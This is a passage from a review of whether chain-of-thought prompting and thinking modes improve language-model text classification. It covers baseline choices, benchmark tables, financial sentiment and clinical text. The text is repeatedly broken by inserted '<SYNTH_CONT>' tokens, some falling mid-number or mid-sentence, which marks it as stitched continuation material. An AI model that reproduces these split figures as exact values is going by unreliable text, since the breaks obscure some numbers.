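Because models differ in how often they reason without being asked, the baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most. Among the 29 open models, switching the baseline reversed the order of 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the template reversed just 4% to 8%. Results were similar for six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, where 9 of 45 comparisons were reversed.

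These reversals affect published conclusions and practical choices. Chain-of-thought prompting is supposed to help larger models more. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series when reasoning was compared with requested answers, but in only four when it was compared with forced answers. Ariel and colleagues also simulated a team that could use reasoning for only a third of its models. If the team used requested answers in practice but chose models by their gains over forced answers, it lost 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500 and 3.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with choosing by gains over requested answers.

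Reasoning should be compared with what the classifier would do without the reasoning prompt. If the program reads label probabilities at the end of the prompt, the model generates no text, so the baseline should be a forced answer. If the program asks for a label and accepts a free reply, the baseline should be a requested answer.

### What carries over to classification

These tests were mainly mathematics, logic and question answering, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much reasoning would help in sorting reviews or news. Within BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks. The test closest to classification was a check in which the software limited forced answers to each question's valid options, which made every answer readable. Switching between requested answers and these constrained ones still reversed the order of 21% of model pairs (78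 of 378), so unreadable forced answers did not cause the reversals.

HotpotQA may better represent tasks on which reasoning adds little. The average gain from reasoning across the 29 models was 0.9 points compared with requested answers and −1.3 points compared with forced ones, so whether reasoning seemed to help or hurt depended on the baseline. Models reasoning without being asked doesn't explain this difference, since forced answers were more accurate than requested ones here and most of the long replies contained no reasoning step.

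A short label leaves less room for hidden reasoning but doesn't prevent it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions. They counted replies with a visible reasoning step, first with the thinking mode off or at its lowest setting, then with an added instruction to answer directly without any reasoning. In a third condition, used with four of the models, the software began the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. All figures are percentages.

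| Type of answer | Replies with reasoning, thinking off | Replies with reasoning, strict request added | Accuracy, thinking off (four models) | Accuracy, reply begun by software (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 | 77.7 | 59.9 |
| Open | 99.7 | 62.0 | 83.8 | 32.8 |

A strict request usually works for a classifier with a few labels, but only a constraint on the output rules out visible reasoning. The type of question matters as well as the length of the answer. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice mathematics questions as yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-32B still showed its reasoning in 37% of replies, down from 87%.

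The last column shows that forced answers can be a misleading baseline. On yes-or-no questions, the strict request left almost no visible reasoning and accuracy stayed at 83.9%, yet beginning the reply for the model lowered accuracy by about 9 points. Lost reasoning can't explain that drop. It probably came from the unusual opening, because some models left the box empty, failed to close it or answered again later, and the scoring used only the first box. Ariel and colleagues found the opposite effect in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which rarely reasoned when asked for an answer but scored 50.7% on MATH-500 with forced answers and 36.2% with requested ones. A forced baseline can therefore exaggerate or understate the benefit of reasoning, so a classification study should ideally report both forced and requested baselines.

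### Models whose reasoning cannot be switched off

With an open model, the evaluator controls the whole text and can get a direct answer even if the model always reasons by default. One way is to leave the thinking section empty, as Kainan and Zychlinski do. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a similar method for four-option questions, in which the software closes DeepSeek-R1's thinking section, opens an answer field and allows a single token. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) instead reports filling the section with a sentence such as "I will answer directly" and sampling 64 answers per question across four such templates. Text like this may have been rare in a reasoning model's training, so a poor direct answer may partly reflect the method used to get it.

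Commercial services increasingly prevent users from turning reasoning off or bypassing it by writing the start of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in these models, and the service rejects any request that includes the start of the reply. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Users can still turn thinking off in some smaller models. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 among those that accept thinking "disabled", except at the two highest effort levels.

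OpenAI names classification as a common use for the reasoning setting "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept that setting. Google also offers no way to turn off thinking in Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Evaluators can only compare less reasoning with more in these models. If high effort scores one point above low effort, that is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how much reasoning improves on a direct answer.

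The visible reply also doesn't reliably show how much a model reasoned. Anthropic bills for thinking tokens even when it returns no thinking text, and OpenAI reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens with each response. That number is worth checking even when reasoning is set to "none". A bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, describes the model using its whole token limit on hidden reasoning and returning an empty reply.

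The condition with reasoning needs the same check, because the model may not have reasoned. Anthropic's models can skip thinking on simple requests, and many inputs to a classifier are simple. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mostly returned bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions even when told to "Think step by step." A study that reports no gain from reasoning in such a case may have compared two sets of direct answers.

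### Other differences between the two conditions

Prompted reasoning and a thinking mode can give different results in the same model. Ariel and colleagues tested eight open models whose thinking mode can be switched on or off. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 95.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and 84.6% in thinking mode. The gap was partly due to truncation, as 11.4% of the thinking-mode responses reached the limit of 30,720 tokens. Models with few truncated responses came close to their chain-of-thought accuracy in thinking mode. Prompted reasoning may not be available in some commercial models, since Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

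Comparing a reasoning-trained model with its base model doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, because the training also changes the model's direct answers. Suppose the base model answers directly with 80% accuracy, and the reasoning-trained model reaches 84% without a trace and 85% with one. Only 1 point of the 5-point difference between the models would then come from the trace.

Format failures can produce a large false gain if they are more common in one condition than the other. On BIG-Bench Hard, a Mistral model with 8.9 billion parameters often wrote its forced answers in a form that strict scoring didn't accept. Chain-of-thought prompting seemed to add 59.6 points under strict scoring but only 33.8 under lenient scoring.

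Testing only one prompt wording is risky, especially for requested answers. On GSM8K, rewording the sentence that asks for the answer reversed the order of 13% of model pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced one. Placing five example questions with bare answers before the real one cut the share of long requested answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, which lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points. The same examples raised forced accuracy by 2.9 points. A study that gives examples in only one condition therefore changes more than the reasoning.

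Sampling temperature had little effect in Ariel and colleagues' test, where five models gained about as much on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0.7 as when they always took the most likely token. A difference in temperature between conditions could still matter for a classifier. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, always taking the most likely label is right every time, while sampling at a temperature of 1 is wrong one time in ten. Temperatures are harder to match with Fable 5.2 because Anthropic tells users to leave the setting alone.

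Class balance can reverse the sign of a gain. For a two-label task in which a share π of the inputs is positive, the change in accuracy is:

change in accuracy = π × (change in recall) − (1 − π) × (change in false positive rate)

If reasoning raised the recall of the abuse classifier from the first section from 80% to 90%, and its false positive rate from 10% to 15%, its accuracy would rise by 2.5 points on a test set that is half abusive. On the website, where one comment in ten is abusive, its accuracy would fall by 3.5 points, even though its recall and false positive rate would be the same as on the test set.

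### A checklist for a fair comparison

- How did the evaluator obtain the direct answer: by request, by beginning the reply, or by limiting the output to the labels?
- How many replies in each condition contained reasoning, including hidden reasoning tokens?
- Did the same model, with the same training, produce both sets of answers?
- Did the reasoning come from a prompt or from a thinking mode?
- How many responses were unreadable or truncated, and does the gain survive lenient scoring?
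- Did both conditions use the same examples and temperature, and several prompt wordings?
- Does the test set have the class balance of real use, and are recall and the false positive rate available separately?

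## Does reasoning improve accuracy on standard text classification?

On common benchmarks for sentiment, topics and sarcasm, chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of five large 2025 models by about half a point on average. Individual results ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of nearly 5, and results for smaller models varied much more. Thinking modes helped most clearly on a task with 27 emotion labels. However, some of the largest published gains and losses come from comparisons that changed other things besides the reasoning.

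### The early evidence

For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers from the same model on the same data. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across the other eleven categories, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. One of those eleven was text classification, which included sentiment, topics, hate speech and misinformation.

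Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics, but only from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from cases with an equals sign in the question or the response. They concluded that reasoning mainly helps a model carry out the steps of a calculation and keep track of the results. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' rule of thumb, which favours tasks with several steps. But none of the 20 datasets was a standard sentiment or topic benchmark, and some baselines in the older papers probably let the model reason before answering.

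Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Text Classification via Large Language Models* that language models did poorly at classification because they couldn't reason well enough about irony, negation and contrast. Their method, Clue And Reasoning Prompting (CARP), prompts the model to list clues such as keywords and tone, then reason from them before choosing a label. For a review that calls a screenplay "so clever you want to hate it", the clues include "clever" and "want to hate it".

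The CARP experiments used a version of GPT-3 to classify two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and three sets of news stories (AG News, with 4 topics; R8, with 8; and R52, with 52). The table shows average accuracy over the five sets, in percent.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Direct answer | Chain of thought | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| 16 random examples | 91.3 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
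| 16 examples similar in meaning | 92.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| 16 examples chosen by a model trained on the task | 94.1 | 94.4 | 96.0 |

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points over direct answers, and CARP raised it by 1.8 to 3.8. With a weighted vote over several responses, CARP averaged 96.4% and set records on four of the five benchmarks: 97.39% on SST-2, 96.40% on AG News, 98.78% on R8 and 96.95% on R52.

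Reasoning accounted for only part of these records. Sun and colleagues chose the examples in the last row using RoBERTa, a much smaller model they had trained on each benchmark's full set of labelled texts. RoBERTa alone averaged 95.4%. Using these examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3's direct answers from 90.0% to 94.1%, more than twice as much as CARP then added. With only 16 labelled texts per class, CARP's lead over direct answers shrank to 0.9 points.

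The clues also seem to have mattered more than the reasoning. Leaving out the clues lowered accuracy on R8 from 98.3% to 95.3%, which is about the accuracy of a direct answer, while leaving out the reasoning lowered it only to 97.8%. GPT-3 wrote the reasoning in the examples after seeing the correct label, and some of it is poor. In one example, it counts "more", "shocking" and "drama" as positive words to justify a positive label.

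Other researchers have since designed similar prompts for detecting sarcasm, identifying an author's stance and assigning several labels at once. CARP's results come from one model, now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how much newer models gain.

### Large models gain about half a point

Guo and colleagues ran TextReasoningBench between December 2025 and February 2026. They tested seven prompting strategies on five datasets and repeated each test five times. Besides AG News and SST-2, the datasets were TREC-QC, which uses six labels to sort questions by the type of answer they need, and two sets of tweets with two labels each, SemEval-2018 for irony and iSarcasmEval for sarcasm. The direct prompt asked for exactly one label, and the chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step."

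The table shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, first for direct answers and then for chain-of-thought prompting. No prompt contained solved examples.

| Model | AG News | TREC-QC | SST-2 | SemEval-2018 | iSarcasmEval | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 83.6 → 86.9 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 71.5 → 76.4 | 53.7 → 60.6 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 → 86.7 | 92.6 → 92.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 85.9 → 86.0 | 75.0 → 75.3 | −0.2 |
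| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 → 84.7 | 85.8 → 86.1 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 79.3 → 74.8 | 67.0 → 64.9 | −1.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 84.8 → 86.9 | 88.2 → 88.7 | 94.7 → 93.7 | 71.6 → 70.8 | 56.4 → 57.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 88.6 | 88.4 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 94.6 | 79.0 → 77.1 | 61.9 → 62.5 | +0.1 |

The average change across these 25 model-dataset pairs is +0.5 points. Scores rose in 15 pairs and fell in 10, and 14 of the changes were smaller than one point. On TREC-QC, which has 500 test questions, one point of accuracy is five questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model to improve on all five datasets, and without it the average change is −0.3 points. It also had the lowest average score for direct answers, while GPT-5.2 had the highest and gained nothing overall. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give little reason to expect larger gains from stronger models.

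Guo and colleagues describe the gains from chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency as "typically +1% to +3% on big models". Their table supports smaller gains of 0.5 points for chain-of-thought prompting and 1.0 point for self-consistency. They also often give changes as a percentage of the original score, which makes improvements on difficult datasets look larger. For example, they report a rise from 53.68 to 63.95, about 10 points, as +19.13%.

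The number of tokens raises doubts about one of the baselines. Guo and colleagues define efficiency as macro-F1 divided by the total number of tokens, so dividing the score by the efficiency gives the token count. For Gemini's direct answers on iSarcasmEval:

0.67 / 0.00000086 ≈ 779,000 tokens, or about 560 for each of the 1,400 tweets

The tweets average 16 words and the answer is a single label, so most of those tokens were probably hidden reasoning. Kimi-K2 used about 13 tokens per tweet in the same condition. The Gemini results therefore seem to compare two kinds of reasoning, and it is reasonable to leave them out. Doing so raises the average change to +1.0 points, but almost all of that gain comes from DeepSeek, and leaving it out as well lowers the average to +0.1.

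### Longer and more complex reasoning

The other strategies produced very different results. The table shows the average change in macro-F1 for the same 25 pairs and how many tokens GPT-5.2 used relative to direct answers.

| Strategy | Method | Average change | Tokens, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one trace | +0.5 | 2.1 times |
| Long chain of thought | one trace with a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 512 | +1.9 | 3.7 times |
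| Bagging of cues | several separate pieces of reasoning, then a combined answer | +0.6 | 4.3 times |
| Self-consistency | majority label from several traces | +1.0 | 13 times |
| Tree of thoughts | a search through branching lines of reasoning | −3.8 | 17 times |
| Graph of thoughts | lines of reasoning that can merge and return to earlier points | −0.1 | 18 times |

Long traces did best, adding an average of 3.8 points on irony and sarcasm but only 0.6 on the other three datasets. Even on the irony and sarcasm tweets, the effect differed sharply between models. Kimi-K2 gained 12.5 points on iSarcasmEval, whereas Qwen3-Max lost 0.8 there and 3.5 on the irony dataset. Tree of thoughts, which is designed for problems that require search, lowered DeepSeek's score on AG News from 81.5 to 65.4.

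The relative increase in tokens also depends on the model. Across the 25 pairs, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting used between 1.3 and 18 times as many tokens as direct answers, with a median of about 4. The ratio was lowest for Gemini, whose direct answers were already long, and highest for Kimi-K2, whose direct answers were very short.

Smaller models' scores changed much more, and in both directions. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting raised their average macro-F1 by 2.5 points, but individual changes ranged from −11 to +22. All four models improved on AG News and got worse on TREC-QC. On irony, Qwen3-8B rose from 44.0 to 66.1, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.2 to 62.0. One small model's result therefore doesn't reliably predict another's, even on the same dataset.

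Solved examples can sometimes replace reasoning. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's score on AG News without reasoning rose from 78.3 to 86.0, higher than its chain-of-thought score without examples (83.9) or with them (85.0). But on irony, examples raised its score without reasoning to only 60.7, well below the 78.2 it reached with both examples and reasoning. When GPT-5.2 was given four examples, reasoning made almost no difference on news, questions and film reviews, but it added 2.5 points on irony and 2.2 on sarcasm.

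### Does reasoning really improve sarcasm detection?

Judging from the published scores, about 200 of the 1,400 tweets in iSarcasmEval are sarcastic, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would be right about 86% of the time. None of the five large models reached that accuracy with direct answers or ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-5.2 came closest at 82.9%, and DeepSeek rose from 58.8% to 66.9%. Across all seven strategies, only GPT-5.2 beat 86%, scoring 86.5% with long traces and 87.4% with graph of thoughts.

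The models do better than such a program on macro-F1, where it would score only 46. Their accuracy is low because they call too many ordinary tweets sarcastic. A model can therefore raise its score by flagging fewer tweets, without getting better at recognizing sarcasm.

The published scores contain enough information to check this. Let TP be the number of sarcastic tweets that a model catches, TN the number of ordinary tweets that it correctly leaves alone, and E the number of errors. For two labels:

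macro-F1 = ½ × [ 2TP / (2TP + E) + 2TN / (2TN + E) ]

We can calculate the number of errors (E) and the sum of true positives and true negatives (TP + TN) from accuracy, then use the macro-F1 score to find TP and TN separately. The results below compare direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting. They are approximate and based on the assumption that there were 200 sarcastic tweets and few unreadable responses.

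| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% → 94% | 46% → 38% | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% → 95% | 19% → 19% | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% → 93% | 28% → 31% | −2.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 97% → 96% | 45% → 43% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 96% → 96% | 36% → 36% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% → 84% | 79% → 46% | +21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 96% | 18% → 50% | −9.9 |

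DeepSeek got better at telling sarcastic tweets from ordinary ones. It caught more sarcasm and wrongly flagged about 100 fewer ordinary tweets, though it still flagged more than a third of all ordinary tweets. GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max hardly changed.

The two small models' results are harder to interpret. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B called about four in five tweets sarcastic. With reasoning, it flagged far fewer and missed more sarcasm. Llama flagged far more tweets with reasoning than without. In both cases recall and the false positive rate moved together, as they do when a classifier's threshold changes. A different threshold on the direct answers' probabilities might have produced some of Qwen3-8B's 21-point gain without reasoning, but Guo and colleagues report only scores based on labels.

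The labels also limit how well any method can do. The people who wrote the tweets reported whether they had meant to be sarcastic, and a short text may not contain enough evidence of the writer's intent.

### Thinking modes and the number of labels

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, studied built-in reasoning rather than the prompted reasoning discussed so far. They used IMDB film reviews with 2 labels, Amazon product reviews with 5, and GoEmotions, a set of short social media comments with 27 emotions. They tested 24 model variants on each dataset with seven numbers of solved examples, from 0 to 50, for a total of 504 configurations. They concluded that reasoning becomes more useful as the number of labels grows.

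Huang and Wang ran seven models with thinking mode on and off. They also compared five reasoning models with their base models. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate its reasoning. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, because the models being compared were trained differently. The table shows the average change in F1, in points. "Best" means that each variant used whichever number of examples gave its highest score.

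| Comparison | Examples | IMDB, 2 labels | Amazon, 5 labels | GoEmotions, 27 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode on or off | none | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Thinking mode on or off | best | −0.3 | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Reasoning-trained model or its base | none | −5.9 | −7.6 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning-trained model or its base | best | −1.3 | −5.2 | +2.0 |

The largest losses come from comparing different models. The study's summary reports a drop of up to 19.9 points on two-label classification, which is the gap between DeepSeek-V3 (97.9) and DeepSeek-R1 (78.0) when the prompt included no examples. With examples, both scored 99.3. R1 can evidently judge film reviews as well as V3, so its low score without examples may have more to do with the instructions or the answer format than with reasoning. When the same model was tested with its thinking mode on and off, the largest loss on IMDB was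 2.2 points.

The averages over all 504 configurations are also hard to interpret. On IMDB, models without reasoning averaged 91.5, with a standard deviation of 20.8. All 12 of these models scored above 94 without examples, so some of their other configurations must have failed badly. Failures that large probably reflect unusable output more than errors in classifying sentiment.

Thinking modes had mixed effects on Amazon reviews. Without examples, the changes ranged from −10.2 points for IBM's Granite 3.3 2B to +12.2 for Mistral's Magistral 24B. With the best number of examples, Magistral lost 0.9 points. On GoEmotions, six of the seven models improved both with and without examples, which is the most consistent benefit in any of these studies. Magistral improved most, from 22.0 to 38.0 without examples. The models still do poorly on the task, and the best score with thinking on was 47.0.

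*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking settings of several Gemini, Claude and GPT models on another two-label task, detecting attempts to manipulate an AI system. Thinking lowered F1 for every model, at least with a short thinking budget or low effort and a threshold of 0.5.

### Is the number of labels really the cause?

Huang and Wang argue that differences between the datasets are unlikely to explain a pattern that appears across seven model families. But every family was tested on the same three datasets, which differ in subject, text length and difficulty as well as number of labels, so testing more models can't isolate the effect of the number of labels. Models without thinking averaged 32.5 on GoEmotions but 96.7 on IMDB, where no method could have added more than 3.3 points.

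The datasets rank differently when gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement. Without examples, thinking closed about 15% of the gap to a perfect score on IMDB, 2% on Amazon and 6% on GoEmotions. By this measure, the benefit doesn't rise steadily with the number of labels. But the IMDB figure comes from a change of half a point, so it doesn't show that reasoning works best with two labels.

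R8 and R52 allow a better test because both contain Reuters news stories, sorted into 8 and 52 topics respectively. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting without examples added 0.3 points on R8 and 2.2 on R52, which fits the theory. With examples, having more labels no longer consistently brought a larger gain. Depending on how the researchers chose the examples, the gain was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.0 points on R8 and 0.5, 0.6 or 0.1 on R52.

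Results from Guo and colleagues don't fit the theory well either. Their four small models lost an average of 6.1 points on TREC-QC, which has the most labels of their five datasets, and gained 3.5 on AG News, which has four labels.

The meaning of the labels may matter more than their number. Huang and Wang suggest that telling disappointment from sadness requires attention to subtle differences in context. Sorting texts into 52 clearly distinct news topics may require less of this attention than choosing between two similar emotions. A cleaner experiment would use the same GoEmotions comments throughout and merge the 27 emotions into progressively fewer groups.

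### Financial sentiment

The clearest losses in accuracy from prompted reasoning come from a task with only three labels. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) used Financial PhraseBank, which contains 4,845 sentences from financial news. Five to eight people with financial knowledge labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral, based on how they expected it to affect the share price. The table compares a direct prompt with one that asked for brief reasoning first.

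| Model | Accuracy | Neutral sentences labelled correctly | Positive sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4% → 74.1% | 72% → 68% | 80% → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.5% → 67.2% | 69% → 51% | 85% → 90% |
| o3-mini | 67.4% → 65.6% | 49% → 46% | 95% → 95% |

Only the first two rows compare reasoning with direct answers, because o3-mini reasons internally whatever the prompt. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost accuracy almost entirely on neutral sentences, many of which it now labeled positive. It also recognized slightly more of the positive sentences. Reasoning thus made it more likely to choose positive over neutral. Human annotators also found that distinction hard, agreeing on it 75% of the time, compared with 99% for positive versus negative.

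Brief reasoning hurt GPT-4.1's performance more on sentences where annotators agreed than on those where they disagreed. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.890 to 0.776 on sentences that all annotators labelled the same way, and from 0.552 to 0.504 on sentences with 50–65% agreement. Reasoning didn't help with sentences that were harder to read either.

The reasoning probably did not cause the whole loss. A fourth prompt asked the model to give the label first and explain it afterwards, so the explanation could not affect the label. GPT-4.1 still scored 0.830 on the sentences with full agreement, 6 points below the direct prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.895 with the direct prompt, 0.865 with the label first and 0.841 with brief reasoning first. About half of each model's loss therefore appeared without any reasoning before the label. The wording of the prompts most likely caused this, and it may also explain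 part of the loss when the reasoning came first.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that longer responses were less accurate. When GPT-4.1 wrote detailed reasoning, its macro-F1 was 0.820 for the shortest fifth of responses and 0.490 for the longest. Models may write more about difficult sentences, so this doesn't prove that length causes errors. Under the direct prompt, o3-mini's scores fell just as steeply with length.

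### What newer classifiers achieve without a trace

Newer direct classifiers leave less room for improvement on some of these tasks. *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) tested two decision models, which answer without a reasoning trace. On 1,000 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna classified 96% correctly and TypeSafe's Jev 92%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 77%, since the 1,000 sentences may be easier than the full set. Both models also reached 94% when sorting sentences into environmental, social, governance and other topics.

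They did worse when the labels were harder to tell apart. One task is to decide whether a sentence from a company report makes a specific statement about the future, a vague one or none. Jev scored 80% and GPT-6 Luna 78%, while FinBERT, a small model trained on labelled sentences for this task, scored 92%. Most of the difficulty was with the vague statements. GPT-6 Luna recognized 53% of them and FinBERT 91%.

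Liu and colleagues didn't test these models with reasoning, so a reasoning trace might help with such distinctions. But to match the trained versions of FinBERT, it would have to help far more than chain-of-thought prompting usually does. On the three tasks for which those versions were available, they led the decision models by 5 to 14 points.

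## Does it help on clinical and scientific classification?

Clinical notes and telescope alerts require more specialist knowledge than film reviews, and two recent studies of them reached opposite results. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average scores of 82 of 95 models on clinical text, while thinking modes raised the accuracy of three large models by 7 to 12 points on astronomical alerts. Part of the difference probably comes from using thinking modes rather than chain-of-thought prompting, because a thinking mode also helped on the clinical tasks. Both results are harder to interpret because some responses were unreadable or truncated.

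### Clinical text

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested models from 2023 to 2025 on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. They compared a direct prompt, which requested an answer in a fixed format with no explanation, with a chain-of-thought prompt, which requested a detailed step-by-step analysis before the answer. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model with either prompt, fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Thirteen models improved, but only three by more than a point.

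These averages cover 87 tasks from a benchmark introduced in *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The tasks fall into eight types, several of which are not classification. The table shows GPT-4o's scores with the direct prompt.

| Task type | What the model does | Measure | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it | accuracy | 87.4 |
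| Text classification | chooses a label such as a diagnosis or a level of risk | accuracy | 69.2 |
| Semantic similarity | judges how similar two texts are | accuracy | 47.9 |
| Entity recognition | finds diseases, symptoms and other items | F1 | 45.3 |
| Summarization | shortens a clinical note | word overlap with a reference text | 33.5 |
| Event extraction | finds items and their details, such as severity | F1 | 29.1 |
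| Question answering | answers a patient's question | word overlap with a reference text | 16.8 |
| Coding | assigns standard medical codes | accuracy or F1 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o's average loss of 3.5 points over the 87 tasks in *BRIDGE* doesn't show how much chain-of-thought prompting hurt classification. The model could have lost 3.5 points on every task, or about 10 points on 30 extraction and summarization tasks and nothing on classification. *BRIDGE* charts chain-of-thought scores by task type for 12 models, but its tables give this breakdown only for the direct prompt.

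Format failures may account for some of the loss. On tasks with fixed labels, a response in the wrong format received a random label from the list. If a share v of responses is valid, a is the accuracy of the valid ones, and a task has C labels, then:

expected accuracy = v × a + (1 − v) / C

If 80% of valid responses are right on a four-label task, a fall in the valid share from 99% to 93% would lower overall accuracy by 3.3 points, even if valid responses remained just as accurate. Wu, Gu and colleagues calculated the valid share for every experiment and found that it varied considerably and was lower for several small and medical models. The average scores therefore reflect both invalid responses and valid responses that were wrong.

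Wu, Xie and colleagues also found the loss with other prompts. They wrote four more pairs, including one with an instruction to reason "like a clinical expert", and tested all five pairs on four models with 70 to 123 billion parameters. Scores fell in all 20 combinations of model and wording, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. The size of the loss varied with the wording, and Qwen2.5-72B lost 1.5 points with one pair and 3.3 with another. Every pair also required a set answer format, so this check can't rule out format failures as a cause.

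Solved examples were much more useful than prompted reasoning. Five randomly chosen examples raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, and GPT-4o's average rose from 44.2 to 52.6.

### Do weaker models lose more?

Wu, Xie and colleagues concluded that weaker models have larger losses. They sorted the models into five groups by direct-prompt score and measured each loss as a percentage of the model's own score. The last column below instead gives the average loss in points, calculated from each model's published scores.

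| Group | Average change, % of the model's score | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | −5.8% | −2.4 |
| Second | −6.7% | −2.6 |
| Middle | −7.2% | −2.4 |
| Fourth | −8.6% | −2.4 |
| Weakest fifth | −9.9% | −1.9 |

The pattern disappears when the losses are measured in points, because the first four groups lost about the same amount and the weakest lost slightly less. The percentages grow because weaker models start from lower scores. Losing 2 points from a score of 20 is a larger percentage loss than losing 2 from a score of 40, but it is weak evidence that the reasoning itself harmed weaker models more.

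### Trace length and medical concepts

Wu, Xie and colleagues also looked for features of the trace associated with larger losses. For four models, they divided each task's inputs into ten equal groups by trace length and compared the two prompts on the same inputs in each group. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% for the shortest traces to 15% for the longest. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

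This is better evidence than Vamvourellis and Mehta's finding that longer responses were less accurate, because the accuracy of direct answers to the same inputs declined much less. Difficult inputs alone therefore don't explain the pattern. But the model determines the length of its own trace, and a trace may grow long because the reasoning has already gone wrong, so shortening it would not necessarily help.

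The relationship is reversed when comparing different models. Among newer models with at least 30 billion parameters, Wu, Gu and colleagues found that those with longer responses tended to do better on English classification. Both findings can be true because models trained to reason write more and are often better, while each model may write most about the inputs that are hardest for it.

A second analysis measured how closely the trace kept to the medical content of the input. Software called cTAKES extracted the set of medical concepts in the input, C_x, and in the trace, C_r. Two measures compare them:

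overlap = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_r ∪ C_x|
coverage = |C_r ∩ C_x| / |C_x|

Suppose a note contains 8 concepts and the trace mentions 6, of which 4 are in the note. The overlap is 0.40, because 4 of the 10 distinct concepts are shared, and the coverage is 0.50, because the trace mentions 4 of the note's 8. Chain-of-thought prompting did less harm when either measure was higher. But direct answers were also more accurate on those inputs, so high overlap may partly be a sign of easy inputs.

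Visible errors in the traces don't track the overall loss well either. OpenAI's o3 checked traces from three tasks on diagnosis and the risk of death, and a clinical expert reviewed a sample of its judgements. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's. Yet GPT-4o lost 3.5 points across the whole benchmark, while Qwen2.5-72B lost 2.8. The three tasks may not represent the other 84.

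### Thinking modes on the same clinical tasks

Many of the 95 models, including DeepSeek-R1, reason before answering regardless of the prompt, so their losses don't show how reasoning compares with answering directly. The Qwen3 models allow a better comparison because Wu, Gu and colleagues tested eight sizes with thinking mode on and off.

The table shows accuracy on classification and inference with the direct prompt, first with thinking off and then on. The last two columns show changes in the average score over all 87 tasks, relative to the direct prompt with thinking off.

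| Parameters, billions | Classification | Inference | All tasks, thinking mode | All tasks, chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32.3 → 44.6 | 51.4 → 65.1 | +5.2 | +1.4 |
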